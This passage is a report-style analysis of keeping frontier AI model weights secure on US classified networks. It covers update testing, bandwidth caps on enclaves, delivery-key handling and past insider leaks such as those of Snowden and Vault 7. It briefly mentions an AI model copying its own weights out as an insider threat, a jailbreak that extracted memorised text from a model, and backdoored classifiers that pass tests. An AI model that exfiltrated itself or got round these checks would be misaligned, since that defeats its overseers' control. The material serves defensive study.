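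Michael's original fear, that a supplier might change the system during an operation, seems to apply more to OpenAI's arrangement than to Anthropic's, yet the department accepted OpenAI's. One difference is that OpenAI agreed to "all lawful purposes" as the general rule, though its contract sets limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The D.C. Circuit majority concluded that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential. The department appears to have given more weight to the contract terms and its confidence in the supplier than to the supplier's technical ability to interfere.

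Having cleared staff on the classified network makes it easier for the department to watch how the supplier makes changes, but it also means a small group of people may be able to change what users can get from the model. A mistaken classifier update could block legitimate work at a bad moment or let through requests that the contract forbids. OpenAI doesn't say whether the department tests each update first or can reject one.

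Classifier updates should be easier to test than new models. A classifier has a narrow job, so the site can run a fixed set of requests through the old and new versions and list every request on which they disagree. If someone other than the engineer who wrote the update reviews the list and approves the installation, the site gets a second check in hours instead of weeks. This would catch mistakes more reliably than sabotage, because a classifier with a backdoor could behave normally on the test requests.

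### Slow updates, rollback and old versions

The site runs an older model while it checks a new one. Suppose that a developer releases a new version every four weeks and that the site needs six weeks to test and approve each one, with the reviews overlapping. Each version would be six weeks old when installed and ten weeks old when replaced. The developer's other customers would be one or two versions ahead throughout.

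That delay would hardly matter for many tasks, but it matters more if the new version fixes a serious fault, such as a widely known way of tricking the model. Because Anthropic replaces Claude models whole, even a narrow fix means another full delivery and another round of tests. A site can sometimes use a classifier to block the dangerous requests in the meantime. It could also have a faster procedure for urgent fixes, with fewer tests beforehand and closer monitoring afterwards, but an attacker who altered a model would probably label it urgent to avoid the full tests.

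A new version that is better on average may still handle one agency's reports badly, or phrase its answers in a way that breaks software built around the old one. The site therefore needs to be able to roll back quickly, and should practise doing so in advance. It should keep the previous weights together with the filters and settings that testers approved for them, because nobody has tested the old model with the new filters.

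An old version's signature remains valid, so a signature check would not stop someone from rolling back to a model that the site had withdrawn because of a fault. The machines that run the models therefore also need a list of currently approved hashes, and changing that list should require two people.

Removing all of a supplier's models takes much longer than withdrawing one version. In March 2026, the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The period ended around September 1, and by Michael's own estimate that month, about a tenth of the classified work had yet to move to other vendors. Anthropic cited the six-month phase-out in court as evidence that the department saw no urgent danger. But the department may have had no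 quick way to replace a model that other systems depended on.

After the last users have moved to the new version, an administrator still has to delete the old weights and remove their hashes from the approved list. If the hashes stay on the list, a copy restored from a backup would pass every check and run as before.

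## Taking weights out, and stopping them from leaving

Most of the controls described so far are for bringing a model in safely. A classified site also has a few legitimate reasons to send weights, or files about them, back out.

### What a site may need to send out

Suppose an agency runs a model on SIPRNet at one base and wants the same model at another. The file would stay at the same classification, so nobody would have to review it for release to a less classified network. But the first site would still have to send a terabyte across SIPRNet or have a data transfer officer write it to a drive. It would be safer for the developer to deliver a fresh copy to the second base. The first site would then have no routine reason to write a complete model to a drive, and anyone reviewing its transfer log could treat such a write as suspicious.

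An unmodified model doesn't need to go back to the developer, which already has the original. The drives that carried it in are usually shredded under the rules for destroying media that have been connected to a classified system.

Fault reports are much smaller but harder to clear for release. If a model mistranslates an intercepted message, the developer needs the prompt and the answer to reproduce the fault, and the prompt contains the message. The report has to pass the same human review as any other outgoing document, and the reviewer may well remove the part the developer needs most. An analyst can sometimes write an unclassified prompt that triggers the same fault and send that instead. Otherwise, the developer needs engineers with security clearances who can study the fault on the classified network.

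The hardest model to export is one that the agency has tuned on its own classified records. The agency might want the developer to repair it, or the developer might want to build the improvements into its next release. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reports that the Pentagon has discussed letting companies such as OpenAI and xAI train military versions of their models on such data. Its source is an unnamed defence official who spoke to MIT Technology Review. The training would be done on a copy of the model in accredited data centres. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. The Pentagon planned to test the idea first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

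Owning the data does not settle who owns the tuned weights, or whether the company may have them back. These questions may not have come up yet. The tuned models that officials described to Vincent in September 2026 run on GenAI.mil, which is unclassified, and no developer is publicly known to have received weights tuned on secret records.

### Whether tuned weights are classified

Executive Order 13526, which governs US classified information, covers material that restates existing secrets or generates them "in new form". Someone who summarises a secret report has to mark the summary secret too. Whether the same applies to tuned weights depends on how much of the training data they retain, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests they can retain a lot.

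In 2025, researchers from Stanford and other universities found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce short passages at least half the time. In January 2026, a Stanford team bypassed the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model, and recovered nearly the whole book using only prompts. The same team recovered only about 4% of it from OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

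A famous novel is an extreme case, because the training data probably contains many copies and quotations of it. A model is much less likely to reproduce a secret report word for word if the report appears only once in the tuning data. However, developers often train on a small tuning set several times, and a model can leak a damaging secret without reproducing a report word for word. For example, a model that has learned a missile's range from 50 reports could reveal it in a sentence that appears in none of them.

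Developers can reduce memorisation by training a model with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one passage can affect the weights. Google used it to train VaultGemma, a small model released in September 2025. Google's tests found no detectable memorisation, but the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. The limit also applies only to single passages, so it would not protect the missile's range if many reports mentioned it.

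Official guidance does not settle the matter. The closest is a March 30 notice from ISOO (2026), the office that oversees US classification rules. It confirms that the existing rules apply to AI systems and prohibits agency staff from entering classified information into any system that connects to the internet or to an environment not accredited for secrets. It also distinguishes "open" systems, which may keep learning from their users, from "closed" ones, which change only when a developer or administrator modifies them. A deployed model with fixed weights is closed in this sense. The notice doesn't address how to classify a model that an agency has deliberately trained on secrets.

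According to *Interim Guidance on Foundation AI models issued by the Intelligence Community*, a published summary, intelligence agencies may tune models on data they have collected, subject to conditions. Under the guidance, acquiring a model doesn't by itself count as collecting its training data. Whether it counts depends partly on whether the agency can access the data in its original form. This may be a sensible test for collection, but it would be a poor one for classification, because classified information is still classified when reworded.

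Contractors tend to take the strict view. Everforth ECS's *Securing Sensitive AI* states that models trained on sensitive data "inherit the same classification". That is a vendor's opinion, not a rule. The post does make the good technical point that someone who can only send prompts has to infer the training data from the answers, while someone who holds the weights can also examine the model's internals. Releasing tuned weights to someone therefore exposes more than only letting them use the model.

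In practice, the older Defense Security Service presumption that such files are classified probably decides the question, because nobody can show that a tuned model contains no classified information. Testers who fail to extract secrets learn only that their own prompts did not work. An agency should therefore assume that tuned weights are as highly classified as the most sensitive record used to tune them, and could write this into its classification guides so that transfer officers do not have to work it out under pressure.

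The developer can learn something from the tuning without receiving the weights. After review, the agency could release a short document with the training settings and test scores, and the developer could try the same method on unclassified data.

Keeping the tuning in a separate file may also help. A common method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter, perhaps a hundredth of the model's size. The adapter then holds whatever the model has learned from the secret records, and the original weights hold only the company's trade secret. The site would still have to protect both files, but it could replace or destroy either one without touching the other.

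### The draft SL5 standard

Classification rules prohibit staff from sending certain material but do not physically stop a terabyte from leaving. The most detailed public proposal for physically preventing this comes from outside government. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), who work with the non-profit SL5 Task Force, published version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March as a preliminary draft. The draft acknowledges contributions from security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic and from a former NSA cybersecurity director, though not their endorsement. Security Level 5 is the highest of five levels for protecting model weights that RAND, an American research institute, proposed in 2024.

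The draft is a proposal for AI developers to use in their own facilities, not a rule for SIPRNet or any other government network. A government site could still adopt parts of it with few changes, because its controls are additions to the NIST catalogue and its building requirements follow those for the rooms where US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence.

The threat model assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of anything public, working for years with up to $1 billion and the backing of a state. The attacker may recruit insiders, tamper with hardware before delivery or break into the building. The draft also counts an AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, but this version has no measures aimed specifically at that. The task force wants developers to be able to reach this level of security by 2028 or 2029.

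The outer layer of the design is a network with no external connections. It can cover several buildings joined by encrypted links. Each link has at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

The weight enclaves are isolated subnetworks inside that network. They hold the most sensitive weights and the systems that need direct access to them, such as those that train the model or run it to answer requests. Each enclave occupies a single facility, and no network cable may join one enclave directly to another. Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, and engineers may not write and run code interactively there. Researchers do their everyday experiments on the wider network, where they can send requests to the model but cannot reach its weights.

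A classified site could use the same arrangement. Analysts on SIPRNet would send questions to an enclave and get answers back, but nobody could reach the weights file with an ordinary SIPRNet account. The enclave's boundary would then be a second barrier inside the one around the classified network.

### A hardware cap on outbound data

A data diode can't protect an enclave's outgoing side, because the model's answers have to leave. The draft instead uses hardware to limit outgoing data to a fixed number of bits per second. This limit doesn't depend on recognising a theft. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its connections, whatever method they used.

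The time needed to send a file is its size divided by the rate:

time = size ÷ rate

A one-terabyte model is eight trillion bits. Through a cap of one megabit per second (Mb/s), it would take:

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000 bits per second = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days

An operator can also start from the time and work out the cap. To make the same theft take two years, or about 63.1 million seconds:

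8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 63,100,000 seconds ≈ 127,000 bits per second, or 127 kb/s

| Model size | Time to leave at 1 Mb/s | Cap that makes it take two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 TB | 46 days | 63 kb/s |
| 1 TB | 93 days | 127 kb/s |
| 2 TB | 185 days | 254 kb/s |

These times assume that the thief has the whole connection for the entire period. The stolen data would actually have to share it with legitimate answers, and the monitoring that the draft also calls for might catch the theft before it finished. Two years is only an example, as Thiergart and colleagues let the figure depend on the size of the model and the attacker the operator has in mind. If developers replace their models every few months, a model that takes two years to steal will be very old by the time the thief has all of it.

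The cap is practical only if the site's ordinary traffic fits under it. English text takes about six bytes a word, so 127 kb/s allows:

127,000 ÷ 8 ÷ 6 ≈ 2,600 words per second

That is nearly nine 300-word answers every second, which should be enough for text at most sites. But a two-megabyte image would take about two minutes, so a busy site that wanted images or video from its model would need a much higher cap or a different control.

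Operators can make room under the cap by sending less data out. The draft suggests removing the reasoning a model writes before its answer, combining results inside the enclave, and moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave with the model. *Haiku to Opus* adds that text usually compresses much better than weights. If compression shrank the answers to a quarter of their size, the site could cut the cap to about 32 kb/s without slowing anyone down, and the one-terabyte theft would take eight years. The same paper proposes a stricter design, in which the most capable model only answers questions in a few bits and a weaker model outside the enclave writes the full text.

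The approach assumes that the weights are far larger than the output that legitimately has to leave, and the draft acknowledges that other controls are necessary where they are not. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that a stolen copy can be much smaller than the file a site normally runs, which weakens this assumption.

A traffic cap designed to protect a large file does little to protect small ones. At 127 kb/s, a ten-gigabyte adapter tuned on secret records could leave in about a week, and a single secret document in seconds. RAND notes that the research insights behind a model can also leak through conversations or a glimpse of a screen. A classified site that caps traffic from the enclave therefore still needs to check the content of what leaves its network.

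Some developers already limit outbound traffic, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) names Anthropic as one of them. It isn't public whether any classified site sets such a limit on traffic from a commercial model.

### Sending the drive and the key separately

A cap that would make stealing the weights take two years would also slow the operator's own transfers. The draft therefore requires that anything too large to send under the cap leave the enclave on encrypted physical media, with suitable physical protection. This could be a serious burden for developers that train one model across several data centres. The draft mentions carrying drives between the centres every day as a possible way to keep the copies synchronised, and lists the problem among its open questions.

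A government delivery has the same basic form, since a drive carries the weights from one protected place to another. The encryption is only as good as the handling of its key, and the draft leaves open how the key should travel. There also seems to be no public account of how developers handle keys for classified deliveries. A cautious delivery could work like this:

1. The destination keeps a private key in its own hardware security module. The developer gets the matching public key in advance and confirms that it is genuine.
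2. The developer creates a new random key for this delivery, encrypts the weights with it and writes only the encrypted version to the drive.
3. A courier takes the drive to the site, where staff check its serial number and seals and report that it has arrived.
4. Only then does the developer send the delivery key, by a different route and encrypted so that only the module at the destination can recover it.
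5. Two people at the site approve the release, and the module uses the key to decrypt the weights.
6. The site checks the developer's signature and installs the model, and the module deletes the delivery key.

The order matters because the developer can still stop the delivery until the fourth step. If the drive goes missing, the developer never sends the key. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so whoever has the drive can't realistically guess it. The developer should use a new key for every delivery, because someone could copy the encrypted drive in transit and wait for the key to leak.

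| Where the weights are | What a thief there could take |
|---|---|
| On the drive, before the key is sent | An encrypted file that nobody can read |
| On the drive, while the key is on its way | The same file, plus a key that only the destination's module can recover |
| On the computer that checks the delivery | The complete weights |
| On the machine that runs the model | The complete weights |
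| On the old drive, after the module deletes the key | An encrypted file, as long as no copy of the key survives |

Encryption mainly protects against loss and theft in transit, including while the drive is with a courier, in a vehicle, at an overnight stop or in a storeroom. It would have protected the weights in OpenAI's briefcases even if someone had overpowered the guards, though neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos has disclosed whether that drive was encrypted.

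Encryption protects the weights only until the site decrypts the file. Under US removable-media policy, the site does this on the stand-alone computer that scans the delivery, so that computer briefly holds a complete, readable model. The site should treat it as part of the destination, keep it in the same locked room as the servers and wipe it after each delivery.

Once the model is running, the weights sit unencrypted in the machine's memory and perhaps in its backups. An administrator may be able to reach them there unless the site has hardware that hides weights even from administrators. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks such hardware among the field's most important goals. The developer can refuse to send the next version, but it can't take back a copy that someone has already decrypted, even by withdrawing the key.

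Encryption also makes the key an attractive target. The key is only 256 bits long, so anyone with a copy of the encrypted drive would need to steal only 32 more bytes to read the whole model. Even under a 127 kb/s cap, the key can leave in two thousandths of a second. No limit on data volume can protect something so small, so the key has to stay inside a device that will not release it.

### A drive carried through the door

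An outbound cap controls a cable. It has no effect on a person who walks out of the building with a terabyte in a pocket. If the walk to the car park takes ten minutes, the weights have left at an average rate of:

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 600 seconds ≈ 13 billion bits per second

This is about 100,000 times faster than the two-year cap allows. Brown and colleagues explicitly exclude this case from their threat model, which assumes the attacker can't copy the weights to a USB drive and has to send them over the network. Their estimates, and calculations based on caps in general, therefore can't be used to predict how long the theft would take someone with physical access.

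The cap may make drives more important. Because large transfers can't use the network, the operator needs people authorised to write a complete model to a drive and take it out of the enclave. Encryption doesn't protect against someone who can write unencrypted weights to a drive, and it protects an encrypted drive only if the person carrying it can't get the key.

The SL5 draft relies on other controls for this. At least two people must authorise any operation on the weights, including a custodian with the highest level of vetting. Two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is in the protected area. Every entrance has a double-door vestibule, mainly to stop someone from slipping in behind an authorised person, but it would not reveal a drive in a custodian's bag. The task force is unsure whether a private company can vet people well enough to resist a hostile state, and suggests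 that government help may be necessary.

A classified site has some advantages in keeping weights from leaving. Its staff already hold government clearances, and SIPRNet machines can't write to removable media by default. But a small group of people still has permission to copy the weights, and the cap on the network doesn't restrain them.

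## Past leaks and infections that used removable media

Since 2010, several authorized users of closed networks have carried large amounts of data out of them. None is known to have taken a frontier model, but most faced, or should have faced, the controls that would protect one. Malicious software has also entered closed networks on drives that people plugged in without knowing what was on them.

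### Manning and the rewritable discs

Chelsea Manning's job as an Army intelligence analyst at a base east of Baghdad gave her access to SIPRNet and JWICS from a secure workroom. In early 2010 she copied more than 700,000 documents and passed them to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked material. They included about 250,000 State Department cables and nearly half a million field reports from Iraq and Afghanistan. Many other SIPRNet users could have opened most of the files she took.

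Chelsea Manning copied classified files to rewritable CDs in the workroom, where soldiers often brought in discs of music and films, and carried them out. Her workstation did not restrict writing to discs. The Defense Department had banned flash drives in late 2008 after malicious code spread on them, but the ban was mainly meant to keep infections out and did not remove disc burners.

The cables came to about 1.6 gigabytes of text, which fits on three CDs. A one-terabyte model would need far more:

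1,000,000 MB ÷ 700 MB per disc ≈ 1,430 discs

Chelsea Manning was caught after she described leaking classified files in online chats with Adrian Lamo, a former hacker, who told the authorities. No monitoring system had detected her. The Army detained her in late May 2010. A court martial sentenced her to 35 years in 2013, and President Obama commuted most of the sentence in 2017.

The order that turned off writing to removable media on SIPRNet came within months and targeted her method. The State Department also disconnected its cable database from the network. In October 2011, Obama signed Executive Order 13587, which required agencies with classified networks to set up programmes for detecting insider threats. These reforms would have made it much harder for another analyst to do the same, but administrators still needed broad access to do their jobs.

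### Snowden's work as an administrator

Edward Snowden maintained computers at the NSA's site in Hawaii as a Dell contractor. Some of his work involved moving large numbers of files between servers. The fullest official account of what he did is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), although much of the public version is blacked out.

According to the committee, he began downloading in bulk on July 12, 2012, using two ordinary download tools that the NSA kept on its networks for administrators. He eventually removed about 1.5 million documents from JWICS and from NSANet, the agency's internal network. That total excludes 374,000 blank documents he downloaded from an Army message system. Downloading so many blank documents suggests that he was collecting in bulk rather than choosing files one by one.

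The NSA had some chances to notice what Snowden was doing. A fellow administrator saw that his personal network drive was using much more space than most people's and asked him why. Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his job. The agency's alerts for abnormal traffic did not go off, because his job involved moving large amounts of data. He also used his administrator's access to search colleagues' drives, and he persuaded several colleagues to give him their credentials. One of those colleagues later lost a security clearance and resigned.

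In late August 2012, he asked for a type of desktop computer that was common at the site and needed no special approval. The committee writes that this set-up "opened up a loophole", but the explanation of how he used it is redacted. The DoD Office of Inspector General says he removed the documents between August 2012 and May 2013, which would fit with his needing that computer to do so.

In March 2013 Snowden moved to another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, for a job with access to more documents. His new desk did not have the right kind of computer for taking files out, so he went back after hours to his old building, a 20-minute drive away, where he had no other reason to be. Comparing door records with job assignments might have exposed those visits, but nobody seems to have done so.

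Snowden told his supervisor in May that he needed two weeks off for medical treatment, then flew to Hong Kong. Booz Allen started looking for him on June 3 and reported him to NSA security on June 5, the day the first article based on the documents he took appeared. By then, almost 11 months had passed since his first bulk download.

#### What is established and what is disputed

The inspector general and the committee agree on the estimate that Snowden removed about 1.5 million documents. He may have given others far fewer, and he says he has never shared the full collection. The Defense Department reviewed all 1.5 million as a precaution, while the intelligence agencies assessed the damage from only a small part of them. As of August 2016, the press had published or referred to less than 0.1 percent of the 1.5 million.

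The medium Snowden used is also uncertain. Motherboard describes him leaving with thumb drives, while his 2019 memoir describes memory cards. The committee's unredacted text doesn't settle this, but one footnote says he was not authorised to take data off the network "for his intended purpose of later transferring it to removable media". Another cites an NSA paper on the purpose of a "functioning CD-ROM and USB drive", which suggests some machine he used still had both.

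Snowden's motives and foreign contacts are more contested, but those disputes don't affect the basic account of how he collected the files. The House Intelligence Committee stresses that he began downloading files two weeks after a reprimand at work, and eight months before the congressional testimony that he later called his breaking point. In a separate summary, the committee alleges that he has been in contact with Russian intelligence services since he reached Moscow. Snowden denies cooperating with them. The committee did not interview him or his co-workers, to avoid disturbing a future trial. Barton Gellman, one of the journalists who received the documents, published a detailed rebuttal of its claims about Snowden's character.

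#### Reforms and the Martin case

The NSA responded with the Secure-the-Net campaign, which included two-person access to machine rooms and limits on administrators' broad access. In August 2013 the agency took administrator rights away from people who did not need them, and by December 2014 it had sorted the remaining administrators into tiers with different levels of access, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General. In 2016 it still had not extended stronger sign-in checks to all its high-risk administrators or fully deployed the technology to monitor what they did. Better monitoring is the most relevant of these reforms to Snowden's case, because he mostly used access he was supposed to have.

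That August, the FBI arrested Harold Martin, another Booz Allen contractor who had worked at the NSA. Agents found about 50 terabytes of data and boxes of paper at his home in Maryland, though not all of it was classified. He had been taking material home for about 20 years. Prosecutors did not establish that he had passed any of it on, and a judge sentenced him to nine years in 2019. Little is public about how he got the digital files out. Dozens of one-terabyte models would fit in 50 terabytes.

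### Vault 7 and the folder that was harder to copy

On March 7, 2017, WikiLeaks announced that it had obtained a collection of CIA hacking tools, which it named Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report*, dated October 2017, calls this the largest data loss in the agency's history. According to *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, the public learned of the report in 2020, after prosecutors had introduced it as evidence in court and the Justice Department had given an unclassified excerpt to a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee.

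The CIA assessed that an employee stole between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data in the spring of 2016. The data came from the network where the Center for Cyber Intelligence developed the agency's hacking tools. The task force could not narrow the range because the network had no user activity monitoring and no robust server audit.

According to the report, most of the sensitive tools were also not separated from one another, users shared administrator passwords, old data stayed available to everyone indefinitely, and there were "no effective removable media controls". The military had disabled writing to removable media on SIPRNet six years earlier.

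The network had nonetheless passed its accreditation, and the task force accepted the unit's claim that it met every agency requirement at the time. Accreditation alone is therefore weak evidence that an insider could not carry a file out. A developer considering a classified deployment would learn more by asking whether the machines can write to a removable drive and who reviews the record of those writes.

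The CIA learned of the theft about a year later, from WikiLeaks. The task force conceded that if the thief had given the data to a hostile state instead, "we might still be unaware of the loss".

#### The case against Schulte

The report does not name the employee. Prosecutors charged Joshua Schulte, a software developer who had worked in the unit and fallen out with colleagues. His first trial, in 2020, ended without a verdict on the main charges. A second jury convicted him in 2022, and in February 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years, a term that also covered possession of child sexual abuse images.

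According to commentary in security writer Bruce Schneier's post *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools*, prosecutors presented evidence at trial that Schulte had put outside CDs and thumb drives into his CIA workstation and copied a backup file that was several months old. There was also evidence that he had tried to make sure a terabyte of data transferred properly and had then wiped two terabyte drives. The commentary dates this to May 2017, but WikiLeaks had already begun publishing by then, so the correct date is probably May 2016. The commentary also describes the task force's range as an early estimate that the CIA later narrowed.

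If that evidence is right, one person handled about as much data as a trillion-parameter model would occupy. That does not prove he carried a full terabyte out of the CIA, but it makes it hard to argue that an insider could not manage a file of that size.

#### What protected the largest files

The task force's explanation of why the thief probably left one folder behind may be the most useful passage for anyone protecting weights. This "Gold folder", also on the network, held the final versions of all the unit's tools and their source code. The CIA judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have it, because it was better protected than the rest and, at several terabytes, harder to export. The CIA also noted that WikiLeaks had published older versions of tools when newer and easier ones were in the folder.

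Size seems to have helped protect the folder, but it is difficult to say how much, because the folder was also better secured and the agency was guessing from what had become public. Drives have also become faster. A portable drive that writes 100 megabytes a second takes nearly three hours to copy a terabyte, but one that writes a gigabyte a second takes about 17 minutes.

Someone who needs most of an afternoon to copy the files is more likely to be interrupted than someone who needs 17 minutes. A site that relies on the size of its weights to deter theft should therefore calculate how long copying them would take with current equipment, and repeat the calculation every few years.

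The task force recommended stricter need-to-know limits for the most dangerous tools, with physical and logical barriers between them. It also complained that no single officer had the power to ensure that all the agency's systems were secure. The public version of its report leaves out many of the recommendations, and the CIA has not published an account of how far it has carried them out.

### Williams and the air-gapped company network

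Peter Williams stole from a company, which makes his case the closest precedent for the theft of a commercial model. Williams, an Australian, had worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, his country's equivalent of the NSA. He then joined the business that became Trenchant, part of the US defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant finds unknown flaws in software and sells intelligence agencies in the US and four close allies tools to exploit them. It keeps its sensitive code on an air-gapped network.

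From April 2022 to August 2025, Williams took at least eight components of these tools and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker. *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* (Zetter, 2026) reports from court documents that he copied the code from the company's networks in Washington and Sydney to a portable hard drive. At home, he removed anything from the code that identified him or the company before sending it to the broker. The size of the files is not public, but exploit code is usually much smaller than model weights.

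Williams had legitimate access to all of Trenchant's products. His copying set off no security alerts, and it isn't clear whether the company had any technical controls on portable drives for someone of his rank. The air gap kept outsiders from reaching the code over the internet, as intended.

#### An inquiry under the thief's supervision

In October 2024, the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its tools. Williams became the company's general manager that month, and Trenchant had him oversee the person who ran the internal inquiry. The inquiry found no compromise of the secure network, except that a former employee had improperly connected an air-gapped device to the internet. The company dismissed one of Williams's subordinates, and prosecutors say Williams stood by while that man took the blame.

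When the FBI interviewed Williams in the summer of 2025, he suggested that someone with access had probably downloaded the code and moved it to something like an external drive. When agents later confronted him with their evidence, he admitted doing this himself. He had kept selling code after he knew about the investigation. The US Department of Justice's *Criminal Information* (2025) includes a separate count for the period from June to August 6, 2025.

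The investigators looked for a breach of the network and missed a person with authorised access. A company that loses model weights could make the same mistake if its investigators report to someone who can copy the weights. They should report to people without access to the weights, at least until they have ruled out everyone who has it.

#### Trade secrets and the price of a theft

Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets, each with a maximum sentence of 10 years (US Department of Justice, *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, 2025). Prosecutors did not charge him with taking classified information. His lawyer told the court that the tools were unclassified "commercial products" and that Williams had sold only the ones he thought least likely to do harm (Zetter, *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered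 to Pay*, 2026). An unmodified commercial model would ordinarily have the same legal status, even if stolen from a classified site.

Williams received 87 months in February 2026, far less than Schulte's 40 years, though their crimes differed. The US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (2026) puts the company's loss at $35 million, a figure Williams admitted in his plea. The figure began as his own estimate of the value of two of the tools. The court ordered him to pay $11.3 million in restitution.

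His contracts were worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, and he received $1.3 million of that for the tools he delivered, according to the US Attorney's Office, District of Columbia's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (2026). Over the same years he earned more than $2.25 million from his job. A good salary and a senior post evidently did not keep him from selling the tools, though his family and lawyer told the court that he was depressed and short of money.

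The US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero and its owner on the day of the sentencing. This was the government's first use of a law against foreign theft of American trade secrets. Trenchant and L3Harris do not seem to have announced any changes to their controls. Without such an announcement, other companies can't tell which missing safeguard mattered most.

### Teixeira and the limits of paper

Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman in Massachusetts, leaked classified information without using removable media. He worked in computer support and had access to JWICS. He first typed out the contents of intelligence reports for friends on Discord, a chat service, then printed documents, took them home and posted photographs of them. Hundreds of documents leaked this way before the press noticed them in April 2023. The US government arrested him that month on charges of disclosing and removing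 classified information, as set out in its *Supplemental Motion in Support of Pretrial Detention*. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 15 years in prison in 2024. Air Force investigators found that supervisors had seen him take notes on intelligence and look up material unrelated to his job, but had not properly reported it. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

A single page can do great damage if it contains the right secret, so blocking drives will never stop this kind of leak. Weights are different. The CIA's task force equated 180 gigabytes with 11.6 million pages in Microsoft Word. At that rate a terabyte is about:

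11,600,000 pages × 1,000 GB ÷ 180 GB ≈ 64 million pages

A thief would also have to print every number legibly and retype it without errors. Paper and photographs remain a risk for passwords, keys and notes on training methods, but stealing the weights requires a storage device or a network connection.

### Infections that came in on a drive

Malicious code can be very small, so the difficulty of moving large files does nothing to keep it out of a classified network. In the two best-known cases, it reached computers that were supposed to be isolated.

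In 2008, someone at a US base in the Middle East plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop. The worm, which antivirus companies call agent.btz, spread through both unclassified and classified networks run by US Central Command. Computers at the time often ran programs on a flash drive automatically, and the worm copied itself onto every new drive plugged into an infected computer. William Lynn, then the deputy defence secretary, wrote in 2010 that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on the original drive.

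NSA analysts discovered the infection that October, when they noticed a program on a classified network trying to contact the outside. The program needed an internet connection to receive instructions, and there is no public evidence that it got any secrets out. Cleaning up the infection took more than a year.

The infection helped persuade the Pentagon to create US Cyber Command and led to the federal policy on checking incoming drives. In November 2008 the department banned flash drives and other portable storage on its networks. It relaxed the ban in February 2010, allowing drives that met new conditions for essential work. The ban was effective, but it made work harder for units in the field, which had relied on flash drives to move maps and reports where networks were poor. A site that depends on drives for its model updates would face the same problem if a new infection led to another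 ban.

Stuxnet was a much more elaborate program. VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian security company, identified it in June 2010 on a customer's computers in Iran. Stuxnet targeted the equipment that controlled centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant with no connection to the internet. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings, and may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially acknowledged it.

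Stuxnet could spread on USB drives through a flaw in how Windows displayed shortcut icons, so disabling AutoRun, the usual advice after agent.btz, would not have stopped it. How it first crossed the air gap at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant is still uncertain. In 2019, the journalists Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence helped get it in, either by installing it from a USB drive or by infecting another engineer's files. According to other accounts, contractors who serviced the plant carried it in unknowingly.

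Stuxnet also used signing keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies, so Windows treated parts of it as genuine software from those companies. The certificate authority withdrew the certificates only after researchers had found them, too late to protect Natanz. Microsoft's August 2010 fix for the icon flaw was incomplete, and the company had to issue another in 2015. Few attackers have the resources that went into Stuxnet, but a hostile state might commit them to attacking a government's frontier models.

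Agent.btz and Stuxnet suggest different precautions for checking a delivery of weights. A separate scanning computer that runs nothing automatically would have had a good chance of stopping agent.btz. It would probably have missed Stuxnet, because nobody had described the program yet and its digital signatures were valid. A better protection against Stuxnet would have been to accept only the expected files, in a simple format, and never connect the drive to the protected machines.

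### The cases compared

The table sorts each case by what happened to the most relevant control. "Absent" means the control did not exist or did not work on the machines involved. "Bypassed by permission" means the person's ordinary authority, or someone else's, got the data past it. "Ignored" means people had a warning and did not act on it properly. Some cases could fit more than one label.

| Case | Volume | Most relevant control | What happened to it | How the case came to light |
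|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manning, 2010 | Over 700,000 documents, with the cables at about 1.6 GB | Block on writing discs | Absent | An acquaintance told the authorities |
| Snowden, 2012–13 | About 1.5 million documents | Alerts for large transfers | Bypassed by permission | Press articles and his absence from work |
| Martin, to 2016 | About 50 TB, not all classified | Not public | Not public | FBI search |
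| Vault 7, 2016 | 180 GB to 34 TB | Removable-media controls and monitoring | Absent | WikiLeaks announcement |
| Williams, 2022–25 | Eight components, size not public | Limits on access to an air-gapped network | Bypassed by permission | Tools found with a foreign broker |
| Teixeira, to 2023 | Hundreds of documents | Reporting by supervisors | Ignored | Posts online and press articles |
| agent.btz, 2008 | A small program | Scanning drives before use | Absent | Unusual traffic on a classified network |
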